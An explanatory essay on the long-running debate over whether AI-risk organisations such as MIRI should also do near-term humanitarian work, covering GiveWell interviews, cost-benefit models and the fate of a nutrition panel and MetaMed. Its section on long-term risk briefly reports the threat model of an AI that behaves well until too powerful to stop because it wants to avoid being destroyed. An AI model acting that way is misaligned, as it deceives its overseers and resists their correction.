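# Should AI-risk organisations also pursue near-term humanitarian aims?

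## What the question is and who has to answer it

People who try to prevent a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence have disagreed since at least 2010 about whether they should also work on problems that hurt people today. Much of the early argument concerned one small charity in California, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The dispute has since spread to academic researchers, large funders and campaigners.

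In August 2010, a reader named Robert Daoust raised the question in a comment on *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends a few to donors. He wrote that he was suspicious of worrying about future suffering while so much present suffering was neglected, and suggested that researchers on AI and human extinction start helping with present problems right away.

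The Institute was already considering a project of this kind. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed its staff and took notes on who did what. It had four full-time employees, a few people on stipends and costs of about $500,000 a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, was writing two books on rationality. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic publications. Two others were preparing work for a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can think across many domains, and Jasen Murray ran a programme for visiting fellows. Michael Vassar, the president, was instead planning a panel of recognised experts who would work out what the scientific literature had and had not established about subjects such as diet and nutrition. Murray understood the plan to include promising young scientists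 doing experiments full time as well. The panel needed funding, and the staff had not decided whether it would operate under the Institute's name.

The time Vassar spent on nutrition was taken from his work on AI, and the Institute admitted in its 2010 overview that it was too small to do all the research it thought necessary. But the nutrition work would benefit people who wanted reliable advice on what to eat. The staff also hoped that the panel would demonstrate their competence to outsiders such as Karnofsky who had seen little from the Institute that impressed them.

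### The risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war or an epidemic can kill millions of people without being an existential catastrophe, if humanity recovers. Much of the special weight people give to existential risks comes from the number of future lives at stake. On the GiveWell blog, Paul Crowley asked how even the most efficient charity for people alive today could match a small reduction in existential risk, for anyone who values total welfare. In the same discussion, Nick Beckstead counted only people already alive and estimated that cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives in expectation, one per cent of the roughly seven billion people then living. Karnofsky accepted Crowley's statement if taken literally, but doubted that any proposal he had heard would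 reduce the risk by a meaningful amount.

Long-term AI risk is the risk of catastrophe from AI systems more capable than today's. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version on which the Institute worked. A machine that could improve its own design would then be better able to find further improvements, and might far surpass human intelligence, a process that I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Such a machine could be deadly without malice, because almost any goal takes energy and materials, and the machine would have a use for those that people need to survive. It might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop, since it could not pursue its goal if its makers destroyed it. The Institute's remedy was what it called Friendly AI, meaning systems with benevolent motives that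 stay the same however much the system rewrites itself. GiveWell's overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, defines the danger more broadly and includes deliberate misuse, for instance as a weapon or a means of social control.

The label "long-term" is historical and does not specify a date. Yudkowsky and colleagues had little confidence that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, but they could not rule out sudden advances and thought it best to plan for an earlier arrival too.

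### Two kinds of help for people now

"Near-term humanitarian aims" can mean general work, such as health care, nutrition and poverty relief, that need not involve computers. Vassar's panel falls under this heading. The phrase can also mean work on the harm that existing AI systems already do to people. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) gives several examples, including racially biased software for assessing criminals that led to harsher sentences for African Americans in the United States, military uses of AI, unsafe medical systems and self-driving cars, and the loss of jobs to machines.

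A good reason to work on near-term AI problems may not be a reason to do humanitarian work unrelated to AI. Baum recommends three activities to people worried about AI of any generation: persuading AI researchers to care about how their work affects society, technical research on making any AI system more beneficial, and public policy to the same end. If he is right, an engineer who makes today's systems safer may also be learning something about future ones. That is a reason for an AI-risk charity to take an interest in biased sentencing software, but not to review the evidence on saturated fat.

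Objections can also apply to some near-term work and not to others. Karnofsky urged the Institute to turn its insights into products in harmless areas, such as speech recognition and translation. The staff were reluctant because knowledge that helps people build general AI might help someone build an unsafe one first. The same worry could apply to technical work on present AI harms, since a method that makes a system more reliable may also make it more capable. It does not apply to a nutrition panel, which does not help anyone build AI.

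Crowley's argument from scale leaves out spillover, the effect of one line of work on the success of another. The argument seems to rule out both kinds of near-term work, since neither a better diet nor a fairer sentence matters much compared with the survival of the species. But if a campaign against biased software also made extinction slightly less likely, even indirectly, Crowley would have to give it full credit for that reduction. Karnofsky claimed a spillover for general work too, writing that "everyday good works" add to humanity's resources and human capital. These are separate causal claims, and evidence for Baum's kind of spillover is not evidence for Karnofsky's.

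### Four parties to the choice

A person chooses what to work on, an organisation assigns its staff, and a funder divides its money. A movement contains many of all three, and they need not all do the same thing. The most relevant movement here is effective altruism, whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its causes include both global health and AI risk.

Even if everyone around the Institute in February 2011 had agreed that AI was the most important problem in the world, they could still have had good reason to do different things. A researcher with a rare talent for the mathematics of Friendly AI should probably have worked on that, because hardly anyone could have replaced her. The Institute had a harder decision. It had four full-time employees and could hardly spare one to work on nutrition, unless its poor standing with outsiders was holding back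 the other three. In that case, the panel might have been a sensible use of Vassar's time.

A donor faced different facts, because the staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding. A donor should consider marginal value, the good that the next dollar does, rather than the average good done by earlier dollars. If the next dollar would have sat unused in the Institute's account, a donor who put AI first could still have done more good by giving it to a health charity, or by keeping it until a better opportunity came up. A donor's answer could also have changed within a year without any change of mind about AI. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell blog that representatives of the Institute now said it could use more money, though they had shown no interest in spelling out how.

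The Effective Altruism Forum post *saving lives near the precipice* applied the same reasoning to the whole field. It argued that the community already seemed to fund every promising project it could find, so something other than money was limiting the reduction of existential risk. Whether or not that was true at the time, it is a claim about donations. It gives a capable researcher no reason to leave for global health and, if anything, a reason to stay.

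The choice is less stark for a movement, because it can divide different kinds of work among its organisations. The Singularity Institute's circle did this in 2012 with the teaching of rationality. In the Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the staff asked supporters to back a move from "a movement-building phase into a research phase", and added that the new Center for Applied Rationality would soon raise money separately. Teaching rationality is not humanitarian work in either of the senses above, but the arrangement would suit a nutrition panel equally well. A supporter who wanted both AI research and better dietary advice would not need one charity to provide both.

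### What an organisation does and what it says it does

Much of the quarrel in 2010 was about what the Institute's staff said in public rather than how they spent their time. Jonah Sinick, then a graduate student in pure mathematics, published *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) on LessWrong, a discussion site Yudkowsky had founded. Sinick wanted more people to take existential risk seriously. He wrote that he had met clever people who might have done so, but that most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible and had become less willing to think about the subject. Sinick objected in particular to remarks that listeners could easily take to mean that Yudkowsky's work was worth more to humanity than almost anybody else's. He advised donors to withhold their money until the Institute made its staff take more care over such claims.

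The Institute could have followed that advice fully without changing its research, starting a health programme or taking an interest in biased software. Sinick later thought he had overstated the problem. In a note of February 2014, he wrote that he had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute and that his criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it was by then. He still considered the concerns legitimate.

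Whether work counts as "humanitarian" can depend on how it is described. A commenter under another LessWrong post, *other existential risks*, pointed out that the Institute had already explained on its website why a good outcome from advanced AI would have a very high humanitarian impact. On that description, the Institute was doing humanitarian work before anyone had thought of a nutrition panel. The commenter thought the site still lacked a page arguing that the Institute's research made the good outcome more likely and that a donation would help.

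A movement has more freedom than a single organisation in both what it does and what it says. In the forum discussion *long termism vs existential risk*, someone replying to the blogger Scott Alexander recommended that effective altruists promote several ideas they believe in, including existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority), and then improve the ones that catch on. A charity with one website and a few spokesmen has less room to experiment, because every reader sees all of its messages.

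Some projects are both work in their own right and a way to present the organisation to outsiders. The Institute's staff wanted academic publications partly for the prestige, and Vassar meant his panel to display skill as well as help people confused about food. Anyone deciding whether to fund such a panel would have needed to estimate both how many people would eat better and how many influential outsiders would think better of the Institute's work on AI. There is little reason to expect the two to be correlated, since a dull review of the evidence on salt might do a lot for public health without impressing anyone who builds AI.

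### The positions and the open questions

Five positions have emerged since 2010. The strictest is that people and organisations able to work on AI risk should do nothing else, since so much is at stake and so few others do it. Others want AI-risk organisations to do some useful work on present problems as well, both for its own sake and to build a track record. Critics such as Sinick would keep the aim as it is but present it more credibly. This can extend to mainstreaming, which means seeking acceptance from universities, governments, the press and the public by changing affiliation, publication or language. Advocates of a division of labour would let each organisation specialise, while funders or the movement as a whole spread their resources over several causes. Some researchers, including Baum, would address present and future AI harms together, through research and policy that help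 with both.

The parties disagree partly because their moral outlooks differ, but they also disagree about three matters of fact. The first is how the Singularity Institute's early choices of name, aim and tone affected its funding and message. The second is whether talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms that AI does now. The third is whether campaigns against present harms bring allies, laws and public support to the work on extinction risk, or compete with it for the same people and money.

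## The case for working on AI risk alone

Those who hold the strictest position argue that people achieve more when each sticks to one kind of work, and that nothing else matters nearly as much as AI risk. Their examples of near-term work are mostly general, such as feeding the hungry or improving health.

### Warm feelings, status and results

Yudkowsky made the argument from efficiency in two LessWrong essays, posted on consecutive days in 2009. The first, *Money*, describes a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen when he could have spent that hour at his office and paid someone to work at the kitchen for five. Yudkowsky thought people make this mistake partly because it hurts to watch a bank balance fall, whereas they can't see how many hours they have left to live. He also blamed the idea that a person who gives only money cannot care very much. In his view, a cheque represents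 every hour of skilled work that went into earning it.

Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions in which a lawyer could reasonably volunteer his time. A lawyer who can't get more paid work has only his time to give. A soup kitchen may need legal help, which he can offer if he sets aside a solid block of time rather than spare minutes over three weeks. He might also need an hour at the soup kitchen to remind himself why he bothers, though Yudkowsky thought he should then send a cheque as well.

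In the second essay, Yudkowsky distinguished three things a donor may want: a warm feeling, the admiration of his friends and the most good for his money, measured in imaginary units called "utilons". He advised donors to "purchase warm fuzzies and utilons separately", and to buy status separately too. A new billionaire could get the warm feeling by anonymously giving $10,000 to a poor student about to drop out of college, and impress his friends by giving $100,000 to a fashionable prize. He should give the largest sum, at least twenty times what he spent on warm feelings, to whatever would do the most good by cold calculation. Yudkowsky thought that a $10 million cheque to a breast-cancer charity would do poorly on all three counts.

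He applied the same test to himself. On a walk, he noticed a parked car with its boot wide open and knocked at the house to tell the owners. Since he already worked for a charity, he wondered whether he could justify spending even those sixty seconds. He answered that small kindnesses restored his willpower, and that he did not trust himself to remain an altruist if he walked past people's problems. The strict position therefore allows for ordinary decency as a way to sustain willpower and altruism, at about five per cent of the budget.

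Yudkowsky gave no evidence for his prices, and the general claim is weaker than it looks. The best purchase for one purpose serves that purpose at least as well as a compromise does, but a compromise serves two purposes with the same dollar. Suppose a dollar buys one unit of good, one unit of warmth, or a compromise that yields the same fraction of a unit of each. The compromise is a bargain whenever that fraction is more than half. Some of his readers thought Kiva, a site for lending small sums to poor entrepreneurs, was such a bargain, because it seemed to do a lot of good and felt wonderful. Yudkowsky asked whether a smaller gift to one person, made face to face, would have felt better still. Even if Kiva was a bargain, a donor who wanted twenty parts good to one part warmth would need only a little of it, and should spend the rest of the money on good alone.

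Vassar's nutrition panel, which had two purposes, was a compromise of this sort. On Yudkowsky's principle, the Institute should have looked for whatever impressed outsiders most per hour of work and left diets to somebody else. Its leadership took a similar view of the commercial products that Karnofsky had suggested. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wrote in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that the staff had often thought about such products, but that these would generally be "large distractions" from the main work. He did want outside credibility, but he said much of it came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which published peer-reviewed papers on the same risks, while his own staff did unconventional things that a university would find difficult.

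### Comparative advantage

*Money* attributes the lawyer's gain to comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo made famous. Suppose two groups, A and B, can each do AI research or health work. The figures are invented, and a unit is a fixed amount of useful work.

| | AI research | Health work |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, if it spends a year on one kind | 10 | 4 |
| Group B, if it spends a year on one kind | 1 | 8 |
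| Total if both groups split their time equally | 5.5 | 6 |
| Total if A does only AI research and B only health work | 10 | 8 |

Groups that specialise produce more AI research and more health work between them. Group A gives up 2.5 units of AI research for every unit of health work it does, while group B gives up only an eighth of a unit. Each unit of health work therefore displaces twenty times as much AI research when A does it as when B does.

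In this example each group is better than the other at something, so the result is unsurprising. *Things I Wish They'd Taught Me When I Was Younger* gives a less obvious case, a lawyer who is better than her cleaner at both law and cleaning. She has an absolute advantage in both but should still hire the cleaner, because an hour of cleaning costs her an hour of legal fees. The same is true of the two groups if B becomes worse at everything and can produce only 1 unit of AI research or 2 of health work in a year. If both groups split their time equally, they produce 5.5 units of research and 3 of health work. If B does only health work and A spends a quarter of its year on it, they still produce 3 units of health work, but 7.5 of research.

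This arithmetic assumes that an organisation can trade one kind of work for the other at a constant rate, which is often false of small organisations. An employee who is good at assembling expert panels may be no use at mathematics, so taking him off nutrition might add little to the research. The arithmetic also assumes that group B exists and will do the health work. If nobody else would review the evidence on diet, the review won't happen if A specialises.

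The figures would be different for present AI harms. If group A could produce either 10 units of research on future systems or 9 units of work on biased software, each unit of the software work would mean giving up only about 1.1 units of research, so A would have much less reason to leave that work to others. The table would not apply to a project that helped with both problems, because it is based on each hour going to one or the other.

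### The argument from stakes

Two groups can use comparative advantage to work out how to produce a given mixture of research and health work efficiently, but not to decide which mixture to aim for. If one unit of AI research is worth more than eight units of health work, group B should give up health work as well, so that the two groups produce only research, 11 units in total. The strict position depends on the argument from stakes to justify that conclusion.

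The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10 trillion stars, and he supposed that some 10 billion people could live around each. On those assumptions, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible, should still put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses hardly any of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

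The argument holds even without space travel, which a later estimate by Bostrom, quoted by Muehlhauser, leaves out. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) further lives of a century each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. No health charity could match that, which is why Crowley's question on the GiveWell blog in 2010 was so hard to answer while accepting its assumptions.

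The case for working on AI risk alone depends heavily on whether people who might never exist should count. In 2003 Bostrom also considered a utilitarian whose duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. For her, sudden extinction would be bad because it would take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion lives. He put that in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, and thought she would need detailed calculations of where she in particular could do most good to choose between causes. He added that if people alive today had even a small chance of living long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, the stakes for them would become enormous too. But she would then have a reason to want technology to arrive quickly as well as safely, because people who died of old age in the meantime would miss it.

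On the narrower view, the cost of reducing the risk matters a great deal. Suppose an event would kill 10 billion people, and spending $10 billion would reduce its chance by one in 10,000. That would save a million lives in expectation, at $10,000 each. A LessWrong commenter who used these figures judged the money better spent on malaria nets. If the same $10 billion reduced the chance by one in 1,000, each life would cost $1,000, and reducing the risk would probably be the better use of the money.

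The stakes are high for every existential risk, but Muehlhauser gave two reasons for putting AI first. The first was that a safe superintelligent machine could help prevent every other catastrophe, whereas protection against engineered viruses would only buy time until the next dangerous technology. The second was that AI was probably the first existential risk people would have to face, and was more likely than a war or a virus to kill everyone, since a hostile machine could hunt down the survivors. Karnofsky objected that Muehlhauser had explained how good it would be to solve the problem, but not how likely a donor was to help solve it.

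### Small chances and Pascal's Mugging

In the 2010 exchange on the GiveWell blog, Ian Turner asked Crowley what would happen if a charity tried to reduce existential risk and ended up destroying life instead. Crowley answered that a donor did not need to be confident of success, as long as the donation reduced the risk by more than a negligible amount when averaged over all possible outcomes.

Karnofsky then said he would count a project as negligible unless it did more for human survival than everyday good works do and appealed for some reason other than "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's. In the EA Forum's reference entry, *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but if you multiply the number of victims by even a minute chance that he isn't, it seems that you ought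 to pay. Most people take this as a sign that something is wrong with the calculation. Karnofsky was also bothered that the arguments he heard for existential-risk charities seemed equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff.

Beckstead replied with the example of voting. In some American swing states, a single vote has about one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks that people who vote there have fallen for a mugger's trick. A person with the same chance of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would reduce the risk by one in a billion on average. Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of effective donations could do that much. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, because millions of other people vote and very few work on existential risk.

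If only living people count, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone alive in 2010, about seven billion people, is worth seven lives in expectation. A generous donor could well save more than that through a good health charity. Beckstead meant the figure as a threshold at which a bet stops resembling Pascal's mugging, and he did not say that donors could achieve no more. Still, a project can meet that threshold and do less good than malaria nets, unless future generations count for a lot.

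Karnofsky was willing to act on small probabilities if he trusted them, and would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. But he had no idea how likely the Institute was to succeed, and suspected that he could not assign a low enough probability to a vague story someone had told him. Beckstead thought a rough lower limit would be enough. For example, he could not say how likely copper was to do very well over thirty years, but he would put the chance at no less than one in a thousand. Karnofsky said he could not set even a lower limit on the Institute's chance of success, but conceded that someone confident it was above 0.01 per cent would reach different conclusions.

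Later writers have mostly defended Beckstead's side of this. The EA Forum entry also compares AI safety with voting and concludes that the case for AI safety is no more like a Pascal's mugging than the case for voting is. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a 2022 essay by Gregory Lewis, uses the example of engineering. Buildings collapse perhaps once in a million years of use, or less, so any one inspection is very unlikely to prevent a disaster, yet people still admire a thorough inspector. The example answers anyone who thinks small probabilities are never worth acting on. It is a poor reply to Karnofsky, though, because engineers can count past collapses, and there are no past existential catastrophes from AI to count.

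The Institute's leaders rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify its work. In May 2012 Karnofsky reported that the Institute's supporters often told him that "even an infinitesimal chance that it is right" would be enough, given what was at stake. He added that prominent people at the Institute seemed to reject the argument as well. Muehlhauser confirmed this two months later and said that the Institute put the probability of a large impact well above tiny. Yudkowsky wrote in comments on LessWrong that he would not take on a long-term project whose chance of saving the world was as low as one in 2,000. He thought that anyone with such poor odds should look for a better project, and that it was bad manners to use the size of the stakes to end an argument about the odds. He expected each additional dollar to have a minute effect, but he thought this was true of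 any large effort and was no objection so long as the effort as a whole had a fair chance.

In a talk supporting the Institute's work, a speaker had estimated that chance. She gave an 80 per cent probability that someone would eventually build advanced AI, 80 per cent that it would kill everyone if it had no safeguards, 40 per cent that people would manage to add safeguards, and 30 per cent that current work would be the reason. The product is between 7 and 8 per cent. Yudkowsky did not endorse the figures and found the two 80s suspiciously moderate, but he pointed out that people start internet companies on such odds. One of his critics objected to the 30 per cent figure. The critic said the question for a donor is whether humanity would survive with the Institute's work and die without it, and thought this very unlikely for a group that had not shown itself impressive at anything else.

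The critic seems right about what the number has to measure, even if 30 per cent was a reasonable guess. Once the Institute stopped appealing to infinitesimal chances, it had to show that its own work made a real difference. In his 2012 review, Karnofsky denied that it did. He also thought that the Institute's arguments, if accepted, would make an AI catastrophe more likely, because they encouraged researchers to build machines that act on goals of their own. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even for a "Friendly" machine whose design 100 leading experts had checked. Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was extremely hard, but argued that failing to attempt it would be worse. If Karnofsky was right, the stakes count against the Institute, because an astronomically large future magnifies harms as much as benefits.

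### When doing something else pays

Even an organisation that cares only about AI risk may do better by spending some of its time elsewhere, if the other work has enough spillover. A simple model gives an idea of how much is enough. It is only an illustration, and its form and numbers are assumptions. Let *s* be the share of the organisation's effort that goes to near-term work. Its output of work on long-term AI risk, relative to what it would produce with no near-term work, is

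*k*(*s*) × (1 − *s*)^*a*

The spillover, *k*(*s*), equals 1 when *s* is zero and rises above 1 if near-term work brings in recruits, money or goodwill that make the remaining AI work more productive. The exponent *a* describes the returns to effort. If *a* is 1, ten per cent less effort means ten per cent less output. If *a* is 0.5, the organisation does its most valuable work first, so the same cut reduces output by only about five per cent. An *a* of 2 might suit a small team that needs everyone on the same problem, and the cut would then reduce output by 19 per cent.

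Near-term work pays for itself in AI terms only if *k* is higher than these values:

| Share of effort moved | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.054 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 25% | 1.155 | 1.33 | 1.78 |

The lower row is roughly the Institute's position in 2011, if one of its four full-time employees had worked only on nutrition. With *a* at 1, the panel would have had to make the other three a third more productive, which is a lot to expect from a report on diet. An hour or two a week would have been easier to justify. When *s* is very small, shifting one per cent of effort is worthwhile if it raises *k* by more than *a* per cent. *Money* cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that leads to the same conclusion: when someone has divided resources well, moving a little more from one task to another brings no further gain.

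Yudkowsky's advice about separate purchases raises another problem for the panel. Suppose *a* is 1, and ten per cent of the staff's time would raise *k* to 1.12 if spent on nutrition and to 1.15 if spent on academic papers. The panel would beat doing AI research alone, but the papers would beat the panel. The Institute had in fact pursued spillover on a large scale for years. Muehlhauser said it had gone through a movement-building phase because a serious research team would need a few million dollars a year and more mathematicians who cared. He counted among its successes a conference and a work of Harry Potter fan fiction, which he credited with catching the attention of mathematicians around the world. His impression was that such writing had made more people aware of AI risk than a stack of careful papers would have. Anyone who defends near-term work by its spillover has to show that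 it would have produced more than the fan fiction did.

The model so far gives no credit for the good that near-term work does in itself. To include it, let *V* be the value of a year of undivided AI work and *N*(*s*) the direct value of the near-term work. The total is then

*V* × *k*(*s*) × (1 − *s*)^*a* + *N*(*s*)

If *s* is 10 per cent, *a* is 0.5 and *k* is 1.05, the spillover falls just short, and the organisation loses about 0.4 per cent of its AI output. If a year of its undivided work would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, *V* is 7,000 lives, counting only the seven billion people alive in 2010. The loss is then about 27 lives, so a nutrition panel that saved 30 people would be worth having. If *a* were 1, the panel would have to save 385.

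With Bostrom's 10 quadrillion future lives, *V* becomes 10 billion. With *a* back at 0.5, the loss is about 39 million lives. A panel on nutrition would not make up that loss through better diets. But if the panel raised *k* from 1.05 to 1.06, the loss would become a gain of about 56 million lives, even if diets did not improve.

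## The case for useful work on present problems

A group that works to prevent a catastrophe may wait a very long time to find out whether its work is any good. Some people therefore want AI-risk organisations to solve a problem that outsiders can check today. The staff could learn from their failures, and any success would show that they are competent, which should bring allies and money. In the spillover model, the useful work would make the remaining AI work much more productive. Early versions of the argument concerned general work such as nutrition, or commercial software such as translation programs, and had little to do with present AI harms.

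Karnofsky gave a short version of this case in a comment on the GiveWell blog in August 2010. He valued future generations, and thought that a project which cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by one per cent would deserve a lot of investment. But he doubted that people reason reliably about such things. He thought projects with "some short- or medium-term tangible impact" were more accountable, more likely to be tested against reality and more likely to succeed. Eleven days earlier, Daoust had gone further. He thought that solving present woes was probably the best way to prevent future ones, and wanted charities for present suffering to take on existential risk as well. If Daoust was right, there was little need for a separate AI-risk charity, whereas Karnofsky's argument would only change what such a charity did with part of its time.

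### The interview of February 2011

When Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and some colleagues from the Singularity Institute, he told them that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a friendly one, if built first, would do astronomical good. But he doubted that this team's work would help. He knew little about AI research, so he looked at what better-placed people did. The famous ones seemed to ignore the Institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally disagreed with them along the same lines as he did. Plenty of impressive people spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, but few endorsed the Institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

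The staff replied that their supporters included Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, found none, and become a donor. Karnofsky had not known about Tallinn and said that talking with him might change his mind.

He wanted more than endorsements, though. He saw little impressive achievement, meaning success at something many people had tried and few had managed, such as patents, publications or commercially viable inventions. The Institute did have publications, but they were in philosophy, and he questioned their relevance. He argued that the Institute's value depended on whether its people had rare insights and unusual rationality, and that such people ought to be able to turn those qualities into something outsiders would recognise,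 even if preventing a catastrophe didn't require a patent. Trying to do so would also test them against something other than their own intuitions.

The staff accepted this standard. They sought publications and more prestigious affiliations, and they offered Vassar's nutrition panel, which they called the Persistent Problems Group, as proof that "skill at making sense of the world" exists. Murray expected the panel's young scientists to be free of teaching and grant applications, and to work among people who wanted revolutionary science from them. The panel was part of Vassar's wider ambition for the Institute to organise good thinkers to solve important problems outside AI.

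The staff also explained that they had so little to show because they had changed direction a lot. Yudkowsky had once been creating a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, but he dropped it after deciding it solved the wrong problem. Karnofsky understood, but said that as an outsider he would still wait for the achievements, which the staff thought was fair.

### The danger of a useful product

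Karnofsky thought that speech recognition or translation products would bring the Institute profits and prestige and give it a hard test. He doubted that the risk of helping somebody build an unsafe AI outweighed these benefits. The Institute's staff disagreed, but said they were still discussing it and might change their minds.

Work on machine translation turned out to be less harmless than it looked in 2011. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Anyone who wanted to slow the arrival of general AI would have had reason to avoid the field. But it is much less clear that a charity with four full-time employees could have sped up progress, since Google and others were working on translation anyway.

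Whether or not the fear was justified, it created a problem, because outsiders cannot tell an institute that withholds its most useful ideas from one that has none. A reader made roughly this complaint in the LessWrong thread *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, a discussion of Karnofsky's notes. He found the Institute's secrecy understandable, but it left him with no idea what a donation would achieve, and it was one of his reasons for not giving. The nutrition panel would have avoided this problem because it could publish everything.

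### A cure for a terminal disease

Karnofsky got to speak with Tallinn on 10 May 2011, and the two edited a paraphrased transcript of the call (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, also took part.

Karnofsky repeated his argument for commercial products and asked whether it was fair. Tallinn said that he cared about the final result. He put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared his position to having a terminal disease, when you are trying to save your life rather than improve it. He said that asking the Institute for saleable by-products was like requiring the cure to have another use. He didn't object to products themselves, which he saw as an obvious tactic for a commercial start-up, and he thought the world needed a variety of teams and tactics.

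The analogy is a good answer to someone who thinks safety research is worthless unless it sells. But Karnofsky was trying to decide whether these were the right people to look for the cure, and a dying patient who cannot test a treatment has good reason to ask what else the doctor has cured. When Karnofsky said he was struggling for a way to evaluate the team, Tallinn replied that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch for the staff as very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. His endorsement was some evidence of the team's ability, but it was weaker because he was a donor.

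The call also produced another argument for working on something else. Tallinn compared their situation to trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei thought this assumed they understood the situation far better than they did. There might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they expected, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky was more willing to assume there was a bomb, but he said that people who know nothing about bombs may be unable to help the bomb squad and should direct their energy elsewhere, "especially when there are other important problems to contend with". He had already compared designing safety tools in 2011 to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

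If that was right, an hour spent on nutrition took nothing away from AI safety, because nobody could yet do useful work on it. Tallinn replied that even if the time was not ideal for building tools, sitting and doing nothing was much worse. He wanted the Institute to work on devices such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a machine down if it departed from expected behaviour. His reply assumes that premature work is at worst wasted, which Amodei had questioned, and does not address Karnofsky's alternative of working on another problem in the meantime.

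### What became of the Persistent Problems Group

The panel got a mixed reception on LessWrong. One commenter thought that a summary of the nutrition literature by careful thinkers would be extremely useful, because the field was full of cleverly disguised bad research. Another asked Vassar for a list of topics and a sample of the finished product. It was also unclear whether the panel was needed, since the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network of researchers with far more experience than the Institute, was already publishing systematic reviews of medical evidence.

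The panel seems never to have met. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), published that August with a letter from Vassar as president, does not mention it, even in the list of what the Institute would do if its fundraising grew by $500,000: hire two more researchers, run a summer programme for mathematically gifted young people, and offer prizes for solving problems related to its mission. The Institute planned to gain credibility by publishing more research on AI, which would also "make direct progress on our core mission", whereas a nutrition panel could offer only credibility.

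Vassar left soon afterwards. According to the LessWrong post *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity*, he went to help found a company called Personalized Medicine after the Summit of October 2011. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012) records his official departure as president. A year later, MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) named his new employer as Panacea Research, and by June 2013 his badge at a conference in New York read MetaMed Research. These were probably successive names for one venture.

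MetaMed was the closest anybody came to building the panel. It employed people who were good at reading research to interpret the medical literature, but it worked for individual paying patients. Accounts of its origin vary. VentureBeat's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed brings personalized health care to the 1 percent* traces the idea to Vassar's time as president of the Institute, when Steve Jobs had pancreatic cancer and Vassar imagined him calling together physicians and Nobel prize-winning scientists from around the world to consider his case. HealthWorks Collective traces the company to Vassar's work with outstanding scientists whom he thought society underused, which sounds much like Murray's version of the panel. Constantin, in *Personalized Medicine For Real*, writes that it was inspired by scientifically literate patients and relatives who had found treatments themselves. One was the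 physicist Leo Szilard, who designed the radiation therapy for his own bladder cancer.

The change from panel to company reduced the public benefit. MetaMed's prices ran from $25,000 for a literature review to a few hundred thousand dollars for a personalised study, according to *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Harper's, 2015). Vassar told VentureBeat that he was open to discussing whether to share findings, but MetaMed would not spend millions trying to convince the public of each one. He still hoped to save a great many lives, but he told the Harper's reporter that the company was "not really about medicine" and that the signal "Hey! Reason works!" mattered most.

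Tallinn became the company's chairman, according to *MetaMed*, an announcement on LessWrong. He had said that a cure for AI risk needed no other application, and he was now helping to run a medical company. These are consistent given what he had said about variety, but his role suggests that he saw some use in the work.

MetaMed failed, and its chief executive, Zvi Mowshowitz, explained why in *The Thing and the Symbolic Representation of The Thing*. The company had assumed that people who believed it could find information that might save their lives would pay a small fraction of what that information was worth to them. Well over a hundred people told the staff they believed it could do this, but most of them bought nothing. Most of the rest chose too small a project and haggled to make it smaller.

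The staff took more than a year and over forty cases to realise that clients were judging the reports by whether they looked expensive and showed a lot of work. One dissatisfied client produced a colourful, nicely formatted packet as an example of what they had wanted. It was completely out of date and lacked the information the client needed. The company began to put its effort into beautiful layouts and authoritative, preferably grey-haired doctors, so that it could still deliver its research alongside them.

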